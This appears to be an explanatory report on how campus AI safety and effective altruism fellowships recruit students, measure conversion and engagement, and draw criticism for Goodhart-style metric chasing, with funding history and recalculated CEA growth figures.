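# Recruitment funnels and conversion metrics in campus AI safety fellowships

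## What is a campus AI safety fellowship, and who runs and pays for it?

A campus AI safety fellowship is a student-run discussion course for other students on the dangers of artificial intelligence. It lasts about six to eight weeks and normally earns no credit. Despite the name, it usually doesn't include a stipend or a research post. Participants read assigned texts and meet once a week in a small group, where a facilitator, often another student, leads the discussion.

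Many people enter the field through the groups that run these courses. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on careers. Chin and Rodskog have an interest in the matter because they lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to start new groups. Between 2022 and 2024, several current and former organizers argued that the courses had become recruitment tools. They objected to counting committed members, to pitches that led to a set conclusion, and to intense retreats. Most were writing about effective altruism groups whose fellowships led on to AI safety, not about separate AI safety groups.

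Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, then use their money or careers to do it. Harvard College Effective Altruism, a student group, starts from the claim that some efforts to improve the world achieve far more than others, and cites the eradication of smallpox as an example. Members work on global health, farmed animal welfare and existential risk, which is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Many are also longtermists, who believe that present decisions should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future.

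AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as research on making a system pursue the aims its designers intended, and some of it is law and policy. People can work on AI safety without being effective altruists, but on campus in 2022 many people were involved in both, because many of the students who feared that a highly capable AI could escape human control had come across the idea in an effective altruism (EA) group.

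### Two courses

The introductory EA fellowship, which the groups at Harvard and Columbia call the Arete Fellowship, covers effective altruism as a whole. Harvard's version ran for seven weeks and covered topics from deworming methods to Bayesian statistics, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* In the fall of 2025, Columbia EA (2025) offered an eight-week version in sections of three to five students with one or two facilitators, and followed each session with a dinner open to other students. *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, by an organizer at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the usual range as two to five fellows and six to ten weeks, and estimates one hour of discussion and two hours of reading a week, or about 24 hours over eight weeks.

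AI comes late in this course. At Columbia, it was the topic of the sixth week of eight, according to the group's former president (Banerjee, 2023, *University EA Groups Need Fixing*). A student could sign up to learn which charities work best and later be discussing whether AI will cause human extinction.

An AI safety reading group starts with AI. Most groups that ran one in 2022 used AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, first put together in January 2021. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work.) Participants met in groups of four to six with one facilitator. They discussed for an hour and a half each week, after two and a half hours of readings and exercises, and needed no background in computing. The syllabus introduced machine learning and the case for existential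 risk from AGI, and then went into research:

- inverse reinforcement learning, or working out what people want from how they behave;
- reward modelling, in which one model learns to predict human judgements and its predictions then steer the training of another;
- scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check;
- agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it is to have goals and act on them.

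The curriculum also had a part on careers in AI safety. Nine university groups ran it in one semester of 2022, including those at Oxford, Cambridge, MIT and Stanford. Columbia's EA group wrote its own AI safety course.

Homework in these fellowships has changed more than the format. At a 2024 workshop, AI safety organizers voted nine to two in favour of doing the reading during the session, since many participants did not read properly at home. At the University of Buenos Aires, most participants did read in advance, but almost nobody did the exercises. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, now advertises a fellowship of two hours a week for eight weeks, with free food and no AI background required. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, took applications for fall 2026 introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy.

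### Funnel and conversion

Organizers use the marketing term "funnel" to describe how these courses fit into a group's work. A funnel represents recruitment as a series of stages, each with fewer people and more commitment than the last. A student hears of the group at an activities fair, applies for the fellowship, finishes it, goes to a conference or retreat, and eventually helps run the group or chooses a career based on its advice. Conversion is a person's move from one stage to the next, especially into the committed core. If 40 students finish a fellowship and ten of them go on to a retreat, the conversion rate at that step is 25%.

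The Pennsylvania organizer placed the introductory fellowship in the early or middle part of the funnel for "highly-engaged EA students" and said its two core purposes were to introduce the ideas and to let organizers pick out the most promising fellows. In that post, the organizer complained that the funnel moved too slowly and thought that eight weeks of short meetings let the keenest students' excitement fade.

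Banerjee went quickly from fellow to group president. He took the Arete Fellowship in the spring of his first year at Columbia and asked the organizers how to get more involved. Three months after joining the movement, he went to San Francisco for an EA conference and, straight after it, a retreat for longtermist organizers. He became president of the group soon after he returned.

This vocabulary is still in use. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that now supports AI safety groups, writes of "top-of-funnel interest" and "career conversions". The dispute was over what organizers did to move people through the funnel, and the terms alone show little about that, since a debating society that emails everyone who stopped at its stall also has a funnel.

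### How many groups there are

In 2022, an organizer trying to list university groups with substantial AI safety activities knew of 16, while there were more than 80 EA university groups worldwide. By November of that year, the same organizer put the number at about 30. By 2024, there were about 70 AI safety groups.

The growth is real, but the figures are not fully comparable. Most groups on the 2022 list were EA clubs that ran an AI safety programme on the side. By 2024, many groups had split from those clubs. New York University's EA club was on the 2022 list, but in July 2026 Chin and Rodskog named the university among schools without an AI safety group. Either the activity lapsed when its organizers graduated, or an EA club with a reading group no longer counts as an AI safety group.

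Later counts are narrower. In fall 2025, Kairos was supporting 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries, but this count excludes groups it didn't support. The most recent count, from July 2026, covers only the United States, where the AI Safety Seeding Initiative found groups at 37 of the top 100 universities.

The groups also vary widely in size. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, the founding notice of an early separate group, reports just over 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. MIT's group now claims more than 300 members and gives them free computing power and an office open 24 hours a day. It expects applicants for membership to have finished the introductory fellowship or have equivalent experience, so the fellowship is also the usual way to join the group.

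### Who trains and pays the organizers

Two organizations supported the campus groups during the years of the dispute. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) trained and advised student organizers and paid for things like snacks and books. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid some organizers for their time through its University Organizer Fellowship.

Banerjee was a paid organizer. He calls the pay "outrageous", though he gives no figure, and points out that other students run their clubs for nothing. He thinks the money did not make him take the role more seriously, and he doubts it did for others, most of whom came from wealthy families. He proposes paying only students in financial need, or cutting the pay to something like $15 an hour if an exit survey shows that it helps somewhat.

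AI safety groups at first had no support organization of their own, so CEA supported them. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023), a planning document for a new post at CEA, records that the centre had piloted its mentoring scheme for EA organizers with AI safety organizers for two semesters. The plan was to build a separate service and move it out of CEA within about six months. That service became the Fieldbuilder Support Program, and Kairos, which started in mid-2024, took it over. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, the organizers of one new group credit the programme with helping them plan their year and apply for funding.

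In 2025, Open Philanthropy transferred responsibility for funding most AI safety groups to Kairos, having already transferred its funding of EA groups to CEA. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the new terms. The fellowship is for organizers, not for the students who take their courses. Each group gets $500 to start with, then further money based on a budget that organizers draw up with a mentor's help. They spend this further money through a capped card. The only personal pay is a stipend for selected graduate students. EA groups cannot apply and must seek funding from CEA instead.

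An AI safety group and an EA group on the same campus now answer to different organizations. Much of the money still comes from one source, Coefficient Giving, but less directly. In 2026 it gave Kairos $50 million over two years for all its work, which includes a research mentoring programme, workshops and an incubator as well as student groups. Kairos reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100.

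### The two central critics

In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a May 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Theo Hawking (2022) describes being put off by a university group. Hawking arrived at university already familiar with effective altruism and looked up the local group, which was advertising walks with a committee member who would talk about the movement and give career advice. To Hawking, the group seemed to be trying too hard and resembled student religious groups. Hawking stayed away and came round to the movement later, through older members who never tried to persuade anyone. Hawking thinks this would have happened much sooner without the encounter at university.

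The post draws on that experience, the stories of four friends and conversations with organizers. Hawking uses these to argue that groups intent on producing committed members will drive away the people most inclined to look for flaws in an argument. Hawking labels parts of this reasoning speculative.

Dave Banerjee saw the same system from inside. He took the fellowship, led a section of it and was president of Columbia EA for a year before he resigned and left the movement. In his August 2023 post, he names *Bad Omens* among the criticisms that changed his mind, so the two accounts are not fully independent. He also says that he wrote more aggressively than he had meant to, and that he knows about other groups from talking to organizers at selective American universities. Neither critic surveyed anyone. Both give detailed testimony from a handful of campuses, against the interest of a movement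 they had cared about.

### Does the criticism apply to separate AI safety groups?

In 2022, most groups running AI safety courses were EA clubs, often with the same organizers for both programmes. At the end of 2023, Covarrubias still expected some of the support for AI safety groups to resemble what CEA gave EA groups. The two kinds of group later grew further apart. At the 2024 workshop, nine organizers voted against the idea that an AI safety group could happily share its socials with the campus EA club, and three or four voted for it. Claims about AI safety groups after that date need evidence from those groups.

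Some of the objections also depend on how an EA fellowship is presented to applicants. Banerjee mainly objected that a course about how to do the most good kept producing people with one answer, AI. A course with AI safety in its title isn't presented as an open search for the best cause, and students who apply know the subject. A narrower problem can still arise if the facilitator treats the size of the danger as settled when students came to judge it for themselves.

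Hawking concedes that the case against chasing committed members weakens too, since one person actually working on AI safety is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who find it important but will not change careers. The concession is limited, because Hawking also holds that the best safety researchers reason unusually well, and a field that puts such people off loses the most. An organizer in Cambridge who replied to the post saw another difference, finding that groups built around a single problem ask for a more manageable commitment and do not have to become part of anyone's identity.

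The complaints about method carry over most easily to AI safety groups. Logging a private conversation in a database without asking, or reading a newcomer a scripted speech, is no better or worse when the subject is AI, though someone still has to show that AI safety groups do these things. For retreats, there is at least a direct connection. Banerjee steered fellows who had settled on AI safety to events that included the Global Challenges Project's workshops, which Kairos took over in 2026.

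## What did organizers count, and why did they seek highly committed members?

Organizers counted committed members because they expected a handful of people to do most of a group's good. On that view, a course that leaves 50 students mildly interested achieves less than one that leads two students to change careers. Most of the published targets and counts come from EA groups, but the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT also published figures for autumn 2022.

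### The engagement growth model

*A model for engagement growth in universities*, posted in late 2021 by an organizer named Nikola, explains the reasoning at length. Nikola had co-founded EA Croatia and then joined the EA community in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the model draws on what Nikola saw in both places. The post opens with a warning that its author is "not very certain in anything".

Nikola claims that a small number of highly engaged people account for most of what the movement achieves, and concludes that groups should try to produce more of them. University is a good time to do this because students have not yet settled on a career and are at an age when people are supposed to change their minds.

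Nikola calls students who need very little persuading "insta-EAs" and wants a club to be visible enough to reach them early, with a stall at the activities fair, a website, stickers and a quick way to arrange a conversation.

The model relies on committed members to influence other students. Nikola argues that people become more committed by spending time with committed people, who draw them into projects, urge them to aim higher and recommend things to read. Committed members also have status in the group, which newcomers want. Most importantly, they show that a person can reorganize their life around these ideas, which most newcomers have never considered. Nikola compares people who know the arguments but do nothing to someone who expects a flood tonight and goes to sleep in the basement.

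The last premise is that high commitment lasts. Nikola expects an indifferent person living among committed people to change faster than a committed person living among indifferent people. Commitment becomes hard to reverse around the time someone changes career plans and becomes embedded in the community. Each new convert can then help convert the next person.

Nikola recommends that at least 30% of the people at any social be highly engaged, and that some socials consist mostly of such people, with "a few promising people sprinkled in". Nikola applies the same idea to retreats, and advises groups not to grow too fast, because each newcomer would then get less time with committed members. Organizers should also be highly engaged themselves, in Nikola's view, because few newcomers will want to be more engaged than their leaders. A campus with too few committed people can invite some from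 elsewhere. In the autumn of 2021, several came from Stanford and Brown to Cambridge and spent much of their time with a few promising newcomers, including Nikola.

The fellowship plays a modest role in this. Nikola says it serves the same two purposes that the Pennsylvania organizer described, and adds that with a set curriculum, organizers don't have to urge newcomers to read one text after another.

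The evidence for the model is thin. Nikola says the premise about lasting commitment comes mostly from intuition. The premise about company rests on observation, but the visitors to Cambridge picked out promising people, and those who became committed might have done so anyway. People already drawn to an idea also tend to look for others who share it.

A commenter on the post agreed that the method would produce committed members but objected that socials for a chosen few could feel like a "cool kids club" to everyone else, and that adding newcomers a few at a time would keep the group small. The commenter suggested one-to-one mentoring as a compromise between this method, which has several committed people for each newcomer, and a fellowship, which has several newcomers for each committed person. Nikola warned that if ideas spread from person to person, poor reasoning will spread too, so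 committed members need high standards. Nikola described how to ensure this as "mostly a mystery to me".

The first premise has lasted longest at CEA. Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's growth work, has since written that its strategy for groups focuses less narrowly on organizers than it used to, but that much of the value still often comes from a small, highly engaged core.

### Who counts as highly engaged

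Nikola used "highly engaged" for people who put most of their energy into the causes that effective altruists favour. Few undergraduates with a full load of classes could meet that standard. The CEA team that supported groups at leading universities instead defined a highly engaged EA as someone who understood the movement's principles well, reasoned well, and was taking significant action based on those principles, such as making career plans.

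CEA used a third measure when it surveyed all EA groups in December 2022. It asked organizers to estimate how many "engaged EAs" they had, and CEA warned that this was not the same as its "highly engaged" measure. To count, a person had to have:

- spent at least 100 hours on EA readings, talks, podcasts or videos;
- been in contact with the group at least twice in the past year, at an event or in a one-to-one meeting;
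- done at least one of four things largely because of EA ideas: taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate part of their income, applied for particular jobs or internships, chosen a degree, or volunteered six or more hours a week on EA projects.

A student who had listened to 100 hours of podcasts, met an organizer twice and applied for one internship would qualify under this definition but not under Nikola's. Only the campus team's test covers how well a person reasons, which is also the hardest criterion for an organizer to judge.

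The growth in engaged EAs depends on how it is measured. Organizers reported 864 in 2020 and 2,078 in 2022, a rise of 141%, but the number of groups giving estimates also rose, from 133 to 177. The average per group rose 81%, from 6.5 to 11.7, which CEA rounds up to a doubling. The median rose from two to six. These figures are organizers' guesses about their own groups, and only 57% of the groups that responded in 2022 made one. They also cover city and national groups, since university groups were only about half of the 309 active groups in the census.

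The engaged members were concentrated in a few places. Each of the 13 groups with the most engaged members had paid organizers equivalent to at least one full-time post. CEA allows that paid staff may have produced these engaged members, or that funders may have chosen groups that already had them.

### How the number guided CEA

In autumn 2021, CEA launched the Campus Specialist programme, which paid people to build up groups at a short list of "focus universities". In its pitch to applicants, CEA quoted the grantmaker Claire Zabel, who thought leading universities "may be the single best overall situation for EA outreach/recruitment". She reasoned that nowhere else had so many extremely gifted people together for years at the age when they take on new values and career plans.

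CEA also estimated the work's value in dollars. CEA's *The recruitment opportunity* uses a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that a person in one of the most impactful jobs creates millions of dollars of value a year. CEA expected its best specialists to help produce about ten such people annually, creating tens of millions of dollars of value a year. It acknowledged that some of the ten would have taken such jobs anyway, which would cut the impact several-fold. These figures are all guesses, but they explain why a campus organizer's salary could look cheap.

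A CEA team member said the team's "guiding star" was working out how to create the most highly engaged EAs per full-time staff member. The benchmark was at least eight a year per specialist. CEA's groups staff gave about half their attention to focus universities. The same team member was fairly confident that by 2025 CEA would fund a specialist who had a good use for $3 million a year on one campus.

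CEA ended the programme in 2022, for reasons that had little to do with this metric. Its head of groups wrote that the team had tried to serve focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups at once, and had served focus universities least well. In January 2022, CEA had asked full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the help they received on a scale of one to seven. They gave CEA's services an average of 4.2 and those of other organizations 5.1. The head of groups also worried that CEA's presence discouraged others from experimenting, and said that the decision did not reflect doubt about the impact of campus work. One of the lessons listed was that it takes at least a semester to find out whether a new metric is useful.

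Open Philanthropy took over funding organizers at these universities. When EA groups later went back to CEA, Open Philanthropy also stopped paying stipends to undergraduates who organized AI safety groups part-time, but kept covering those groups' expenses.

### Targets and results since 2024

CEA returned to leading universities with a pilot programme at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Joris, McCurdy and Dial (2024), in *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, set targets for each group to reach by the 2026–27 academic year:

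- eight or more new highly engaged people a year, taking significant actions motivated by EA principles;
- 50 or more students completing the introductory fellowship;
- 15 to 20 members attending EA Global, CEA's main conference series, or one of the related EAGx events.

If all eight came through the fellowship, about one in six graduates would have to become highly engaged. CEA had earlier expected the same number from each Campus Specialist.

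Joris and colleagues added a footnote saying that they did not want organizers to "naively optimize for these goals" and might change the main metrics. In another footnote, they conceded that organizers had sometimes been overzealous but said that the groups were now "pretty far from that world". They also wanted at least two of the ten groups to become models of good community building and good reasoning, but gave no way to measure the reasoning. An organizer checking progress at the end of a semester would therefore have had numbers for recruitment and only an impression of the rest. Whether a footnote is enough to prevent naive optimization is part of the dispute over Goodhart's law.

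In February 2026, CEA's Angelina Li published results for 2024 and 2025. Several of the growth rates are wrong. For three of them, CEA seems to have printed the new count as a percentage of the old one, so it reported a rise from 36 to 84 as 233% growth instead of 133%. The table recalculates the rates for the university groups and for EAGx conferences.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth as printed | Growth from the counts |
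|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot groups: people at introductory events | 205 | 638 | 211% | 211% |
| Pilot groups: fellowship graduates | 113 | 235 | 209% | 108% |
| Pilot groups: highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | 233% | 133% |
| Groups with standard support: fellowship graduates | about 650 | about 700 | 9% | 8% |
| Groups with standard support: highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | 135% | 38% |
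| EAGx attendees | 2,866 | 3,238 | 20% | 13% |

The corrected growth is still large, especially in the pilot. If the pilot still had ten groups in 2025, they averaged about eight highly engaged members and 24 fellowship graduates each. They appear to have met the first target and reached less than half of the second. The comparison is loose because the target is for new highly engaged people, and the count may include students who joined earlier.

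Pilot groups also grew much faster than groups with standard support, from 36 people to 84. The extra mentoring may have helped, but the pilot groups started from a low base, and CEA had chosen ten famous universities for the pilot.

Conversion rates and totals can move in opposite directions, so an organizer's year can look good or bad depending on which is used. In 2024, the pilot groups had 55 fellowship graduates for every 100 people at introductory events. In 2025, the number of graduates doubled but attendance at the events tripled, so the rate fell to 37 per 100.

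CEA sorts people across all its programmes into tiers of engagement. The tier for those starting to take substantial action grew from about 3,900 people to 4,900, or roughly 25%. CEA places anyone who attends EA Global in this tier because it considers the conference's admission standard similar to the tier's. It accepts that this method will often be wrong about individuals. CEA also encourages the groups it mentors to send committed members to these conferences, and suggests holding sessions where members apply together.

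CEA also tracks what participants do afterwards. By its count, recent participants now making significant contributions, mostly in recognizably high-impact jobs, rose from about 2,250 to 2,700. CEA describes this measure as unfinished because the count leaves out donations and less obvious kinds of work. A new staff member, hired to set up evaluation, told a reader that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority.

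### The Harvard and MIT funnel

The AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT ran their introductory fellowship together in the autumn of 2022. They advertised it through advanced mathematics and computer science courses and through friends of members, and presented AI safety first as an interesting technical problem. In December, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reported that more than 230 people had applied, about 130 had enrolled in 13 reading groups, and about 60 were still attending.

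About 57% of applicants enrolled, and about 46% of those who enrolled were still attending in December. About 26% of all applicants were therefore still attending by then.

The organizers gave only combined figures for the two campuses but said that MIT lost many more people. They suspected that this was partly because MIT's program started later and had no office, fewer friends took part together, and people there tended to dislike reading groups. They also blamed the order of the syllabus. Many participants liked the recent work on interpretability (research into what goes on inside a model) best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. Two smaller groups on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants over the same period.

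These rates are useful for finding where people leave, but much less so for finding out why. Roughly 100 applicants did not enroll, and the figures do not separate those the organizers rejected from those who changed their minds. Similarly, a student who stopped coming in the fifth week may have found the argument weak, accepted it and wanted something more advanced, or had exams.

Members who stay don't necessarily agree either. In a reply to the post, an organizer of the AI safety group at the University of Southern California wrote that a large share of its members were still unconvinced that AGI threatens human existence this century.

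Organizers can also raise a retention rate by admitting fewer people. If Harvard and MIT had taken only the 65 keenest applicants and kept 45 of them, retention would have been 69% instead of 46%, but 15 fewer students would have remained at the end. Retention rates also don't show what the 60 students who stayed would have done without the fellowship. Some had applied because they already knew advanced mathematics or machine learning and were looking for a problem to work on, and they might have found AI safety by themselves.

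The organizers listed among their mistakes giving so much attention to introductory courses that they had too little left for existing members.

### People on other paths

Before most of this happened, Agarwalla and Khandelwal (2021), two members of the movement, had questioned the funnel itself in *The funnel or the individual*. They examined an older version that CEA had used for years. Its later stages were "contributors", who would make significant sacrifices to act on EA ideas, and a core of people who had devoted most of their resources to those ideas.

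They objected that this measures what a person gives to the movement, which may differ from what the person does for the world. The funnel also assumes that people move in one direction, which implies that the straight route to the core is best. It leaves out people who use EA ideas in their work but rarely come to events, members who value the community but will never reach the core, and people who leave. Organizers learn little about those who leave because people who stay are easier to count.

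In 2019, Agarwalla helped interview about 22 effective altruists who were considering or going through a career change. One, whom the post calls Daniel, hardly took part in the community, trained as a nurse practitioner and planned to give away half his income. Edward came across EA ideas between 2007 and 2011 and donated on and off for years. He got seriously involved only in 2018, and then wanted to move into AI alignment. Carla had worked in technical AI research but found that it did not suit her. She felt guilty about leaving a priority career and turned to mental health. Campus organizers who tracked these people through a funnel for two semesters would have counted Daniel and Edward as losses.

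As an alternative, Agarwalla and Khandelwal proposed following each person's relationship with the ideas through discovery, learning, exploration, a major life change and long-term retention, with several possible routes between these stages. They acknowledged that this approach is harder to track, gives organizers little help in deciding whom to spend time on, and ignores the possibility that some people will achieve far more than others, which is the premise of Nikola's model. The interviews were with people in the middle of an EA-inspired career change, so they missed those who had left.

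The 2022 census gives the objection some support outside universities. Most types of group reported more engaged EAs than regular attendees, the reverse of a funnel's shape, so many of their most committed people did not attend events regularly. University groups were an exception, with fewer engaged members than regular attendees, as expected in a funnel.

Agarwalla and Khandelwal thought the funnel was reasonable for an organization that is hiring, or for people with similar paths. An AI safety group that trains computer science students for research jobs fits this description fairly well. A general EA fellowship fits it less well because its members may reasonably end up in nursing, global health or AI, so counting those who join the core will miss much of what members do.

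## Can counting committed members spoil what a group is for?

Counting committed members can spoil a group if organizers start doing whatever raises the count, even at the expense of what the count was supposed to track. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* applied the law to EA student groups, and nearly all the evidence on either side comes from EA groups.

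### Hawking's four premises

Commitment is easy to see, because an organizer knows who comes every week and who has changed career plans. Hawking asks whether one effective altruist in government is worth more than a hundred civil servants who have thought seriously about effective altruism and would take a call from a committed member. Hawking doesn't know, but points out that only the one effective altruist is easy to present as a success. A friend of Hawking's went to an introductory talk and now has a career that 80,000 Hours recommends. When she faces a big ethical question, she still asks herself what an effective altruist would do. She never joined, because she felt she couldn't half-join, so a count of committed members leaves her out.

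The second premise is that losses are hard to see. People who leave after one talk rarely explain why, and if an organizer asks, they may say whatever ends the conversation fastest. Few will tell an organizer that his or her enthusiasm put them off. Others hear from friends that the group is a cult and never turn up. The Harvard and MIT organizers could only guess why more than half of their students had stopped attending.

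Third, new organizers inherit the target without the reasons behind it. Hawking thinks the people who set the strategy pictured a larger movement that also reasoned well and worked well together. By the time the plan reaches a second-year student, all that remains is to spread enthusiasm and have more committed members by summer. *University groups as impact driven truth seeking teams*, a 2024 post, describes similar advice to organizers, who are told to work backwards from having the most impact. This leads them to ask how a group can "make" motivated and competent people.

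High turnover makes it harder to pass on the reasons. According to *Student group organising is hard and important*, organizers have a couple of years at most to find a successor, often inherit no written notes and have no manager. In 2022, CEA's programme for new groups required at least one organizer to have spent 25 hours on EA ideas, about as long as one introductory fellowship takes. A commenter on Hawking's post worried that this might be too little, and someone who worked on the programme replied that 25 hours was a minimum and that they also screened applicants in other ways.

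The last premise is that recruits later recruit people like themselves. Organizers pass their methods on to the members who liked those methods, and the methods that are easiest to copy spread fastest. Hawking notes that if a movement doubled every year, half its members would always be in their first year. CEA's recent growth is slower. At 25% a year, about one member in five is new, or somewhat more if newcomers also replace people who left. Student groups turn over faster because their members graduate.

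### Alice and Bob

Hawking illustrates the argument with two imaginary students at the first session of an introductory fellowship.

Alice has argued with communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and members of the far right. She is an undergraduate and the facilitators got their arguments from professors, so she expects to hear some she can't answer and doesn't treat that as a reason to agree. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the facilitators thank her, don't really reply, and build the rest of the session on the same assumptions. One of Hawking's friends described almost exactly this happening at a real fellowship.

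Bob arrived at university without much direction and secretly wants someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him. He isn't sure they are right and doesn't know how he would find out if they were wrong, but accepting them would give him important work and a close group of friends, so he wants them to be true.

An organizer with a free hour and a target to meet will probably spend that hour with Bob. Hawking accepts that this may be the right choice in any single case, but the harm comes when organizers at many universities make the same choice for years. The movement's leaders had recently listed the skills it most lacked, and technical AI expertise came sixth, behind skills such as policy expertise, management and the ability to work out what matters most. Hawking thinks people with that last ability are the most likely to find flaws in a first pitch.

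Banerjee describes in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* how he divided his time as an organizer. In the last week of a fellowship he led, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three.

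CEA's own head of university groups, Jessica McCurdy, shared Hawking's worry. In a talk in early 2023, later published as *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, she described a "Skeptical Serena" who asks whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of an action. The organizer, who is trying to talk to as many people as possible, gives her a confident answer and moves on. McCurdy said that a group run this way fills up with agreeable people, and that Serena may resist better versions of the arguments later. She also warned that easy measures such as attendance can falsely reassure organizers. Her evidence was anecdotes from years of working with organizers, and she later thought that she had become too worried about the risks. By 2023, both sides accepted that groups could go wrong in this way and disagreed mainly about how often it happened.

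### A numerical example

In an example with invented numbers, a group meets 50 Alices and 50 Bobs. If the organizers use a pushy method, one Alice and ten Bobs become committed members. If they use an open method that gives objections proper consideration, four Alices and six Bobs do. An organizer who looks only at the count will choose the pushy method because it produces 11 committed members rather than 10.

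The new members run the group the following year and again attract 100 newcomers. Suppose half of the newcomers come from the general student body and are evenly split between Alices and Bobs, while the other half are friends of members and have the same mix as the membership. Each method converts the same share of Alices and of Bobs as before.

| | Pushy method | Open method |
|---|---|---|
| First-year newcomers | 50 Alices, 50 Bobs | 50 Alices, 50 Bobs |
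| First-year members | 1 Alice, 10 Bobs (11) | 4 Alices, 6 Bobs (10) |
| Second-year newcomers | about 30 Alices, 70 Bobs | 45 Alices, 55 Bobs |
| Second-year members, on average | 0.6 Alices, 14 Bobs (14.6) | 3.6 Alices, 6.6 Bobs (10.2) |

In the second year, the pushy group's lead grows from one member to more than four, so its organizers will think they were right. But over the two years it has recruited between one and two Alices, while the open group has recruited between seven and eight.

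The example does not prove that the open method is better. In the first year, that method ends up with three more Alices and four fewer Bobs, which is worth it only if an Alice contributes at least a third more than a Bob. Over both years, it ends up with six more Alices and about 11 fewer Bobs, so an Alice has to contribute almost twice as much as a Bob. Hawking's argument therefore holds only if pushy methods put off people like Alice and such people are worth considerably more to the movement than those who replace them.

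People can also filter themselves out after they have joined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, called this "evaporative cooling of group beliefs". A liquid cools as it evaporates because the fastest molecules escape first. In a group, the doubters leave first, and those who remain are more certain on average. If five members are 90%, 90%, 80%, 50% and 40% confident in an idea, their average confidence is 70%. Once the two doubters leave, the average rises to about 87%, which can look like growing agreement to those who remain, although nobody has changed their mind.

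### Grants judged by career changes

CEA has also used career changes as a measure. Harri Besceli managed CEA's Community Building Grants programme from 2018 to 2021. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (May 2026), he writes that the programme decided whether to keep funding a group mainly by looking at case studies of members who later got potentially impactful roles. He now calls this a mistake.

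Besceli is concerned that organizers often gave members one-to-one career advice while their own funding depended partly on what those members decided. He says he would be very wary of a university careers counsellor whose job depended on students entering particular careers. He doesn't know exactly what effect the policy had and gives no case of an organizer who gave bad advice because of it. He suspects funders still commonly judge groups this way, but says he doesn't know. His experience is with EA groups in general, so it is indirect evidence about student groups and weaker evidence about separate AI safety groups.

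His account also complicates an earlier reply to Hawking. A commenter on *Bad Omens* agreed that "highly engaged" measures agreement and ignores competence, but had found that organizers at several leading American universities knew the difference well. In conversation, these organizers described their targets as good research, jobs and new projects. Besceli, who had run a programme on a similar basis, thinks career targets distort more than engagement targets. An organizer who needs members in recognizably impactful jobs has a reason to restrict their choice of career, which an organizer who wants more engaged members can leave open.

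Research output is also a flawed measure. Another commenter on Hawking's post warned against encouraging AI safety researchers to produce impressive-looking work, because the field gets little meaningful feedback on its most important problems.

Besceli extends the criticism to CEA's current strategy. In February, *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) had reported growth of 20–25% at every tier of engagement, without lower standards. Besceli objects that growth is only good if the community is working well. He thinks people who share the movement's principles but doubt its usual conclusions seem less "aligned", are less likely to get opportunities and gradually leave. People who already agree are easier to engage, so he expects efforts to raise engagement to speed this up.

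McCurdy replied in the comments on Besceli's post. She agreed that effective altruism should stay an open question, but argued that a question nobody acts on doesn't help anyone, and said CEA's metrics are meant to track whether people act. She acknowledged that every metric has drawbacks and a risk of Goodhart effects, and asked readers for evidence of where CEA was damaging the community's health. She did not address Besceli's account of how the grants programme had judged groups.

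Other commenters challenged the evidence. Tristan Katz wrote that Besceli had offered very little of it, relying partly on friends' remarks and Twitter posts, and that groups in Switzerland still ask newcomers to rank causes for themselves. Katz compared an organizer to a science teacher, who can explain settled findings and still encourage students to question them. When asked whether the movement's conclusions were as secure as cell biology, Katz said economics might be a better comparison.

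James Herbert pointed to a 2024 survey of the community. Overall satisfaction was stable, and newer and older members rated themselves about equally likely to stay, but older members were less satisfied. The survey only weakly supports the evaporative cooling theory, and it can't confirm the theory or rule it out because people who have already left are unlikely to answer.

Richard Ngo, who created the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, commented that he thought it very plausible that the rest of the movement would end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. He considered this mostly bad, and took it as a reason not to judge student groups by career placements. Another commenter replied that jobs at Anthropic are a tiny share of those that 80,000 Hours recommends. People in AI safety disagree about whether working at such a company reduces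 the danger or adds to it, so a funder takes a side whether it counts these jobs as successes or leaves them out.

### Does pay change what organizers believe?

Banerjee's complaint about his "outrageous" pay was partly about appearances. He was sure that if Columbia's student newspaper learned the amount, it would soon publish an article attacking effective altruism. A commenter on his post quoted Open Philanthropy's pay range for undergraduates in the United States, which was $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, scaled down for part-time work. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. The full-time range comes to $22.50 to $40 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour year. A commenter who had attended Haverford College remembered campus jobs paying $9 to $10 an hour.

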